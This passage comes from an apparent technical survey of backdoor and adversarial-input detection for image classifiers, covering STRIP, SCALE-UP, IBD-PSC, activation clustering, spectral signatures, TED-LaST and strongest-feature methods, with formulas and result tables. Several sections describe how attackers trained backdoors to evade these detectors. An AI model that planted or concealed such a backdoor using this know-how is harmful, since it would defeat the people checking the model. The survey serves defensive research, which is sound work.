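$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\big).$$

$R_i$ is a small trained network, and $v_i^{\text{old}}$ is the old classifier's vector for the same image. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no entry can change by more than 0.1. A practical drawback is that the old classifier must process every input too.

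Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three datasets of small images and three changes of classifier, using only detector-aware attacks in the final evaluation. Averaged over all conditions, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave 0.299, so it tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Transfer helped most when the new classifier came from a different family, with an AUROC of 0.850 compared with 0.781 for training from scratch. But with only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch did better, at 0.789 compared with 0.764.

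The informed attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 85.0% to 9.0%. The detector still ranked most attacked images above most clean ones, which is stronger evidence than we have for the other recent detectors, because those were tested against attackers who ignored them. But at a fixed threshold it correctly identified only 70.8% of inputs as attacked or clean, far too few for screening live inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no results for uninformed attacks on the same detectors, so we can't tell how much knowing about GraphRectify helped the attackers.

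The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. The single-step gradient-sign attack lowered the AUROC to 0.836, whereas a 100-step attack left it at 0.912, even though a longer search should evade the detector at least as well. The 100-step attack may have optimized mainly for fooling the classifier, or it may have searched poorly for inputs that would also pass the detector. In either case, 0.877 is better read as an upper limit on GraphRectify's performance against a determined informed attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far name stronger adaptive attacks as a next step.

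## Recognising triggered inputs by how stable the prediction is

A backdoor trigger often makes a prediction very hard to change, and a defender can test for this instead of checking whether the input's internal features lie in an unusual place. In poisoned training data, the trigger appears on pictures of many different things, always with the attacker's label, so the model learns to give that label whatever else the picture contains. To test an input, the defender disturbs it enough to change an ordinary prediction. If the label stays the same, the input may contain a trigger.

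### STRIP: blending the input with clean images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, disturb an input by superimposing other pictures on it. The method has five steps.

1. Draw $N$ images at random from a small set of clean images.
2. Blend each one with a copy of the input.
3. Run the blends through the target model and record the class probabilities.
4. Compute the entropy of each blend's probabilities and take the average.
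5. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

In one example, the input is a handwritten 8 and the backdoor's target class is 7. Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied. When they added the trigger, a small square in the corner of the 8, the model classified every blend as a 7.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. If blend $n$ has probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$ over $M$ classes, then

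$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

With ten classes and an even spread, every $y_i$ is 0.1 and the entropy is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If the model puts 99% on one class and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine, the entropy is

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 \;-\; 0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{9} \approx 0.014 + 0.098 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}.$$

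The average $H$ measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, not whether the blends get the same label. If ten blends of a clean image get ten different labels, each with 99% confidence, $H$ is still only 0.11 bits. STRIP therefore works best when blending a clean image lowers the model's confidence as well as changing the predicted label.

To set the threshold, the defender measures $H$ for clean images, fits a normal distribution and picks the value that, say, 1% of clean images should fall below. This requires no triggered examples. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs for each backdoor, with $N = 100$. On handwritten digits, at a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of inputs with the square trigger and none with a heart-shaped trigger. On CIFAR-10 with a small and a large trigger, and on traffic signs with the small one, it missed none even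 at 0.5%.

Digits were probably harder because the model stayed confident about many blends of clean digits. Its predictions on blends of clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2 bits, compared with about 1 bit on CIFAR-10. The threshold for the square trigger at a false positive rate of 1% was therefore only 0.026 bits, which corresponds to about 99.8% confidence in one class. A triggered digit whose blends all got 99% confidence would have passed as clean.

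Gao and colleagues built a backdoor to evade STRIP. They blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs became so similar that STRIP could no longer separate them. But the entropies of clean inputs rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who checked this would have good reason to reject the model.

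### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

STRIP needs the model's class probabilities, which an online service may not provide. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, use only the labels. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cap the results at the maximum brightness of 1, and count how often the label stays the same. If $C(x)$ is the label of image $x$ and $S$ is the set of multipliers, the score is

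$$SPC(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A high score suggests a trigger. With five multipliers, the score can take only six values, which limits the choice of threshold. If 10% of clean images keep their label at all five brightness levels, any threshold that catches triggers will also flag at least 10% of clean images.

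Guo and colleagues noticed that predictions on clean images are much more stable for some classes than for others. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this using the mean and standard deviation of the score in each class, measured on 100 clean images per class. The correction helped only slightly, raising the average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.933.

STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.758 on the same attacks. It did well on fixed patches but scored 0.475 on WaNet, which warps the whole image, and 0.498 on ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image. Blending probably damages such subtle triggers along with the image content. Without the class correction, SCALE-UP scored 0.918 on WaNet and 0.945 on ISSBA.

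The theory behind SCALE-UP is less convincing than these results. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model that classifies images by their similarity to the training examples. They prove that a triggered image keeps its label when its pixel values are multiplied, if the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison a much smaller share of the training data. In an experiment with a poisoning rate of 0.4%, fewer than 70% of triggered images fooled the model, but SCALE-UP detected the successful ones with an AUROC above 0.95. The proof does not cover such low rates, so the effect is not fully explained.

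An attacker who knew about SCALE-UP could evade it. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored model to stop giving the attacker's label when a triggered image became brighter, which lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. But random noise that hardly affected the ordinary backdoor made the new one fail much more often, so a defender could add noise to every input. The attacker could respond by including noisy triggered images in the training data.

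### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model

Multiplying pixel values has a limit, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, point out two ways this can make SCALE-UP wrong. A clean picture made of pure black and white pixels doesn't change, so it keeps its label and looks triggered. A trigger can also disappear, as when a white square sits on a background of brightness 0.4 and multiplying by 3 turns the background white too.

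Hou and colleagues leave the image alone and amplify the model instead. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations $a$ that they receive:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. IBD-PSC multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and working backwards until the model misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. From that point it makes five amplified models, each with one more amplified layer than the one before. An input's score is the average probability that the five models give to the label the original model chose. IBD-PSC flags the input if its score exceeds 0.9.

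To explain why this works, Hou and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. In a backdoored model, the target class must include triggered images of every kind, so they argue that its distribution is the widest. Far enough from the centre, the widest distribution is always the most likely source of a point. Suppose an ordinary class has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on some feature, and the target class has mean −2 and standard deviation 2. At a feature value of 3, the ordinary class is about 28 times as likely. At 10, the target class is about 600,000 times as likely, although 10 is closer to the mean of the ordinary class. Amplification pushes features outwards, so clean images of other classes should eventually get the target label, while triggered images already have it.

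The stability of triggered predictions is well supported, but the wide target class is at best part of the reason. If it were the whole reason, clean images of the target class would also keep their label and cause false positives. But in a test on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch as the trigger, IBD-PSC flagged only 0.2% of clean target-class images. Hou and colleagues found that the amplified models tended to move such images to other classes, which they call unexpected. The results of *PSBD* (2024), which looks for poisoned training images by applying dropout, also fit the theory poorly. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of clean training images changed label and almost no poisoned ones did, but the clean images mostly moved to a class other than the attacker's target.

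The table gives the AUROCs that Hou and colleagues report for all three methods on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance (PhysicalBA) | 0.884 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image (Blend) | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Pattern generated for each image (IAD) | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
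| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Invisible pattern for each image (ISSBA) | 0.364 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Transformation of the whole image (BATT) | 0.449 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

On traffic signs and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, IBD-PSC also scored at least 0.94 against each of these attacks. *TED++* (2025) still counts it among the most effective defences. But it needs the model's weights, so a customer of an online service can't use it.

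Scores for the older methods vary a lot between research groups. On the same dataset, SCALE-UP's AUROC on WaNet was 0.918 in its developers' tests and 0.672 here. Gao and colleagues reported no errors for STRIP on a semi-transparent cartoon that covered the whole image, but here it did no better than chance on a faint pattern of the same general kind. *NCCR* (2025) gives STRIP a score of 0.742 on such a pattern. The strength of the trigger, the network and the training procedure can all differ between tests. This variation is a reason to be cautious about any developer's comparison with rival methods, including NoiSec's reported lead over SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC.

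Hou and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to classify clean images correctly even when its layers are amplified. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 11 of 12 tests and fell to 0.819 in the other, which used the WaNet attack. They explain that IBD-PSC chooses its layers after training, so it usually amplifies different layers from those the attacker prepared for. An attacker could prepare for many choices of layers at once.

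### Fragile adversarial inputs and stable triggers

Many detectors of adversarial inputs look for unstable predictions rather than stable ones. An attacker who wants the smallest possible perturbation stops soon after the label changes, leaving the image just across the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance can change the label again. A trigger has to work on images of every class, so it usually moves them well past the boundary.

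Clean images lie between these extremes, which makes it hard to build one detector for both attacks. A detector that flags unstable predictions will make triggered inputs seem safer than clean ones, and one that flags stable predictions will do the same for adversarial inputs. The strength of the disturbance also matters, because a weak one leaves both clean and triggered predictions unchanged, while a strong one changes both clean and adversarial predictions.

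In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) detect both adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers with two tests in a row. They make 100 altered copies of the target model by adding random noise to the weights of its last layers, then count how many copies give an input a different label. The first test adds a little noise, and an input whose label changes often is probably adversarial. Inputs that pass go to a second set of copies with more noise. If an input's label rarely changes there, it may contain a trigger. Using a second test can increase false positives. If each test wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, the pair flags up to 2%.

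Adversarial predictions tend to be less stable than triggered ones, but an attacker can make them stable too. Feinman and colleagues saw this under dropout when BIM pushed inputs well past the class boundary, and Crawford and colleagues saw it when they flipped and cropped strongly perturbed images. Such inputs would probably pass the first test. The second test might catch some but would label them as triggered.

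*STEP* (2026) addresses only backdoors and disturbs recorded speech in two ways. One destroys the words, for example by mixing in another person's speech, and the other keeps the words but adds noise or changes the acoustics. A detector trained only on clean recordings learns the normal response to each kind of disturbance and flags inputs that depart from it. The method therefore doesn't need to assume in advance whether a malicious input will be more or less stable than a clean one.

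### Adversarial detectors applied to backdoors

The double noise test was one of four methods that Jin and colleagues adapted from adversarial inputs to triggers. The second predicts a label from the activations at each layer and checks how often it switches from one layer to the next. An attacked image tends to resemble its original class in early layers and the wrong class in later ones. The third is the kernel density score that Feinman and colleagues used. The fourth estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input's nearest neighbours are spaced:

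$$LID(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance from the input's features to the $i$-th closest clean example of the predicted class. If the $k$ closest examples are all almost equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and the score is high. This is typical of an input that lies outside the clean examples.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the AUROC for Carlini–Wagner adversarial inputs and the second is the AUROC for triggered inputs.

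| Images and trigger | Noise in weights | Label switching | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, pattern across the image | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

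Jin and colleagues conclude that the methods detect triggers more accurately than the adversarial inputs they were built for. This is true on average, with a mean AUROC of 0.917 for triggers and 0.886 for adversarial inputs. But triggers scored higher in only 10 of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in five. Three of those five used the noise test, the only one of the four methods that measures stability. The largest gains came from kernel density, which measures where the features lie, so most of the advantage came from the features' location.

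They compare adversarial, triggered and clean inputs in three ways. Predictions on adversarial inputs are the most sensitive to changes in the model, predictions on triggered inputs are the least sensitive, and those on clean inputs fall in between. Activations across layers look similar for the two attacks and differ from those for clean images. Features near the end of the network are often further from clean ones for triggered inputs than for adversarial inputs. The pattern spread across the face images was an exception to this last finding, and both feature-based methods did worse on it than on adversarial inputs. The other three triggers were plain squares, so these experiments are weak evidence about subtler backdoors.

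Jin and colleagues also tried an adversarial detector that compares the model's predictions before and after reducing the number of colours or smoothing the image. It failed to detect triggers because the predictions hardly changed. The noise test took between 230 and 437 milliseconds per image, whereas an ordinary prediction took less than 8.

### Where the stability signal fails

When a trigger works only on certain inputs, the predictions it causes lose much of the stability these methods rely on. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify triggered images from seven chosen classes as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2% of those images, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Because the prediction depends on the image's content as well as the trigger, blending the image with another can change it. STRIP's entropies for clean and triggered images still differed somewhat,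 but Gao and colleagues accept that a defender would need examples of triggered images to rely on the difference.

Triggers made separately for each image cause related problems, though the results are uneven. STRIP and SCALE-UP detected IAD's generated patterns on CIFAR-10 with AUROCs above 0.96, but on the ImageNet subset the AUROCs fell to 0.528 for STRIP and 0.322 for SCALE-UP. Abbasi and colleagues warn more generally that attackers can get around test-time defences, including detectors that disturb the input, by using triggers that adapt to each image or withstand transformations.

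Clean inputs with unusually stable predictions are the main source of false positives. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hou and colleagues, SCALE-UP flagged 54% to 94% of clean images from the attacker's target class, depending on the attack, and 19% to 29% of clean images from other classes. IBD-PSC did much better on most attacks, but against WaNet it flagged 69.2% of clean target-class images and 8.2% of the others. If all ten classes are equally common, that is about 14% of clean inputs, despite an AUROC of 0.984.

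When some classes have many more training examples than others, the stability of the model's predictions can also vary for reasons unrelated to any trigger. *RPP* (2026) reports that STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all became less reliable as this imbalance grew. Most of the datasets on which researchers develop these methods have equal class sizes, as did the paper's most balanced setting, but real image collections are often uneven.

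All three methods also assume that the input contains the trigger. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, found that backdoors triggered by faults inside the network still worked against existing defences that make this assumption.

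## Finding poisoned training examples in the model's internal features

A stability test can find a trigger only when an attacker uses it. A defender who has the training data can instead search it for poisoned examples by training a model on that data and examining the model's internal features for each example. The model is useful even though it was trained on the poisoned examples, because that training leads it to process them differently from clean ones. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker may both get the label "speed limit", but the model reaches that label through different features.

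### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method that needs no trusted data.

1. Train a network on the untrusted training set.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and group them by class.
3. Compress each example's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation.
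4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three checks, and the most reliable was to train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. Clean examples should mostly get their existing label, while poisoned ones should mostly get the class they came from. The score is the number of examples that get their existing label divided by the number that get the most common other label. Over ten classes, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so a threshold of 1 separated them.

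The other two checks need no retraining, but they are weaker. The first treats an unusually small cluster as poison, but one clean class split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split in a class of warning signs with 30% poison. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. That score was 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without poison.

Clustering the model's internal features separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. With 10% poison in each class of handwritten digits, it sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews where 10% of the "negative" class were positive reviews with an added signature. Accuracy was still 99.9% when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class and poisoned with 4s, 5s and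 6s.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because a backdoored network must still distinguish clean examples of the two classes. A poisoned 6 labelled "7" keeps many features of a 6, so it stays close to the real 6s. Training does not require the network to separate 7s from 8s once they share a label.

The method is likely to struggle with clean-label attacks, because the labels are already correct and the retraining check should find nothing wrong. The poison rates tested were also high, and an attacker who needs fewer examples leaves a smaller cluster to find.

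### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in feature space along which the poison stands out. Let $R(x_i)$ be the internal features of example $i$ in a class of $n$ examples. They subtract the class mean $\hat R$ from every feature vector and stack the results into a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector $v$ is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each example then gets the score

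$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the defender expects at most 500 poisoned examples in the class, the method removes the 750 with the highest scores, one and a half times that number. It does this for every class and then trains a new network on the remaining examples.

The poison affects $v$ because it adds variance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariances of the clean and poisoned features, and $\Delta$ the difference between their means. The covariance of the whole class is

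$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term appears only along the direction from one mean to the other. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples, so that $\varepsilon = 1/11$ and $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) \approx 0.083$. If both groups have the same spread along that direction and their means are $s$ standard deviations apart, the poison multiplies the variance there by

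$$1 + 0.083\,s^2.$$

For $s = 4$ the factor is 2.3, and for $s = 1$ it is only 1.08. Suppose the clean images have another direction with 1.5 times as much variance, such as light versus dark backgrounds. The poison still determines $v$ at $s = 4$, but at $s = 1$ the background does, and the method removes images with unusual backgrounds.

The scores also overlap more when the shift is small. If the features are Gaussian and the method has found the right direction, removing the 750 highest-scoring examples catches about 473 of the 500 poisoned ones at $s = 4$, but only about 134 at $s = 1$.

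Fewer poisoned examples weaken the signal too. With 50 instead of 500, the factor at $s = 4$ falls from 2.3 to 1.16, although each poisoned example is as unusual as before. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups well if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the example with 500 poisoned images, this requires a shift of about $8\sigma$. Tran and colleagues didn't try to make the constant as small as possible, so the method can work at smaller shifts, as it does here at $s = 4$. But the guarantee covers only large ones.

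The tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Each attack added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) to images of one class and put them into another class of 5,000 images, in numbers equal to 5% or 10% of that class. In one case, mislabelled cars raised the largest singular value of the "cat" features from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

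In the main results, the method removed every poisoned image in nine of 16 attacks. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. Even when 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, the success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. So the defender doesn't have to find every poisoned example, at least when the attack needs a couple of hundred to work.

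The network had learned the backdoor least well in that case and the next worst, which had 24 images left. This is reassuring, since a trigger that hardly affects the features may not control the label reliably either. However, Tran and colleagues reported results from the layer where the method removed the most poison on average. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't choose a layer this way, though the method also worked at many other late layers.

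*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the technique to models of program code. Every attack the paper tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. The method has difficulty detecting poison at such low rates unless the trigger shifts the features far, because the added variance depends on $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

### When the two groups overlap

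Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal features. A backdoor can work without this separation, because the model only has to give triggered inputs the attacker's label, and it can do that even if their features lie among those of clean examples. The groups can overlap even when the attacker doesn't try to make them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, for which the features of poisoned and clean images don't separate well. Researchers have also built attacks to remove the separation.

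*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness by following an input $x$ through all the layers instead of relying on its final position. Its detector checks inputs at test time and doesn't search the training set. At each layer $l$, it ranks a set of clean examples by their distance from $x$ and records $K_l(x)$, the rank of the closest example from the predicted class.

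Suppose a trigger makes the model classify a dog as a cat. In the first layers, the picture's closest neighbours may be dogs. If we rank the training examples by how close they are to the picture, the nearest cat might rank 40th, 25th, 3rd and 1st over four layers. For a picture of a real cat, the ranks might be 3, 1, 2 and 1. Both pictures end up closest to a cat, but the changes in rank add up to 39 for the dog and 4 for the real cat.

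An earlier version of the detector, called TED, compared these ranks with those of clean examples from all classes. Some classes naturally have much more varied ranks than others, so a triggered input could look normal by that broad standard. TED-LaST compares an input only with clean examples of its predicted class $\hat y$, and it also gives each layer a weight:

$$TED^*(x) = \big[K_1(x)\,w_{1,\hat y},\; \dots,\; K_N(x)\,w_{N,\hat y}\big].$$

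The weight is higher at layers where the clean examples of class $\hat y$ form a more distinct group. A separate outlier detector for each class then tests whether the weighted ranks are unusual.

Mo and colleagues tested 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images from each of two datasets, using two attacks designed to remove the separation, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

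| Images and attack | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 8.2 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.9 | 79.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 11.8 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 6.8 | 60.1 | 98.0 |

The scores in the first row imply that TED caught about 57% of triggered images and TED-LaST about 93%. Mo and colleagues also designed more complicated attacks, in which one trigger could lead to several target classes. TED-LaST's lowest F1 score against these was 85.6, on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it scored between 87.1 and 98.1.

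These results show that an attacker can hide the separation at the end of the network without hiding it everywhere. But the attacks had no term for fooling TED-LaST's score, so an attacker who knows about the defense might do better. TED-LaST also needs 200 trusted clean examples per class, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures need none. Mo and colleagues set the false positive rate at 5%, which is too high for screening live inputs.

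### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, a defender can't distinguish a trigger from any other feature that predicts a class. Most defences treat poisoned examples as outliers in otherwise normal data. To identify an outlier, a defender must know what normal data look like, and nobody has a precise description of the distribution of natural images.

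They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made a network trained on these pictures more likely to classify them as cats. But a network would learn the same thing from cat pictures that happened to contain many hats. In the second example, they didn't change the training data, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball".

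The hats and a malicious trigger differ in who put them there and why, which the training data don't record. A defender might still want to know about the hats, since an attacker could exploit them even if nobody planted them. But then the defender is looking for any feature with too much influence, and has to decide where to set the threshold.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, and that an attacker can try to violate it. Latent separability is one. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model classify clean ones. (Formal proofs that some backdoors can't be found are a separate matter, which the discussion of shared failures takes up.)

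### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to violate, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they consider many networks, each trained on a random subset $S'$ of the data. Let $f(z; S')$ be the margin by which such a network favours the given label of an example $z$ that it wasn't trained on. For a feature $\phi$, they average this margin over examples $z$ that have the feature and over subsets that contain exactly $k$ examples with it:

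$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S') \;\big|\; S' \text{ has } k \text{ examples with } \phi\big], \qquad s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

The strength $s_\phi(k)$ is the effect of adding one more training example with the feature. A few more pictures of a rare dog breed help a network recognise that breed, but a few more pictures with grass change very little.

A working trigger must be strong for some number of poisoned examples. With none, the network ignores the trigger and $g_\phi(0)$ is low, but $g_\phi$ is high with all of them because the attack works, so it must rise somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

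The defender doesn't know which examples have the trigger, so the method has to find them. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which approximate the margin on $z$ by adding up one weight $w_{z,i}$ for each training example $i$ in the subset. A positive weight means that training on $i$ makes the network favour $z$'s label more. If a group $G$ contains all $p$ examples with some feature, out of $n$ in total, the strength of that feature is approximately

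$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G} w_{z,i}\right).$$

The method scores a group of training examples by the average support its members give one another, minus the average support they get from the rest of the training set. Poisoned examples should strongly support one another because each helps the network learn the trigger. The method starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as doing so raises the score. It then removes the examples that appear most often in the final groups.

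Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption itself on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Knowing which examples were poisoned, they estimated the trigger's strength at every training example. In seven versions, these estimates ranked poisoned examples above clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the remaining version, which had mislabelled examples at a poison rate of 5%, the AUROC was only 0.609. Each network had trained on half the data, which already contained so many poisoned examples that adding another had almost no effect. The trigger's strength at that point was therefore close to zero, even though the trigger worked. $g_\phi$ must rise somewhere, but not necessarily at the value of $k$ where the defender measures it.

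Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.993. Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem with using half by looking at the strength of a trigger they already knew. But a defender who didn't know the trigger would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which was right. They couldn't choose the size from the poison rate alone, because another version of the experiment with mislabelled examples at the same rate didn't have this problem.

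When the method had to find the poisoned group itself, its AUROC fell to between 0.744 and 0.955, which was still enough to disable the attacks. The table shows the accuracy on triggered images after each defence removed the training examples it flagged and a new network was trained on the rest. A low value means the backdoor still works. Without any attack, accuracy was about 87%.

| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
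|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Mislabelled | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Mislabelled | 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Mislabelled | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| Correctly labelled | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correctly labelled | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Correctly labelled, simpler attack | 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
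| Correctly labelled, simpler attack | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

Activation clustering, which was nearly perfect on digits, had almost no effect on the mislabelled examples here. Spectral signatures did well on most of the correctly labelled examples but failed on mislabelled ones when they made up 5% of the training set. This may be because, unlike in the original tests, the poisoned images were too numerous and varied to treat as a few outliers in a single direction. The rates here are shares of the whole training set, so 5% of 50,000 images is 2,500. If these are all added to one class of about 5,000, they make up roughly a third of it. They probably also came from many different classes, whereas Tran and colleagues took each attack's images from one.

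The strongest-feature method was the most consistent in the comparison, but not always the best. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, gave higher accuracy on triggered images in the first six rows but lower accuracy in the last two (82.3% and 71.3%). The strongest-feature method also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, since it removed 10% or 20% of the training set in every case. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each version of the data to estimate the weights, which is feasible for small images and a small network but would take far too much compute for a large model.

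### Triggers that nobody planted

Other models also respond to accidental triggers like the tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models. These are patterns that work like triggers although nobody poisoned the data. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of them.

Activation clustering also failed to expose images carrying a natural trigger. The test compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained these images. If the two kinds of image formed separate clusters, the mixed sets should have had higher silhouette scores, but the scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones.

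This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' objection. A natural trigger probably uses features the model already associates with the target class, so images that carry it can end up among that class's ordinary examples. Searching the training set can't solve the problem, because there is no poison to remove. Natural triggers also complicate the search for planted backdoors in a finished model, since a scanner may flag a class that simply has distinctive features.

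### Suppressing what belongs to the class

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, try to separate a class's own features from those of a trigger. Their method tests a trained model, not individual training examples. Many detectors of this kind search for the input that most strongly activates each class, and report a backdoor if one class responds far more strongly than the others. A class with distinctive natural features can cause a false alarm or hide the response of the real target class.

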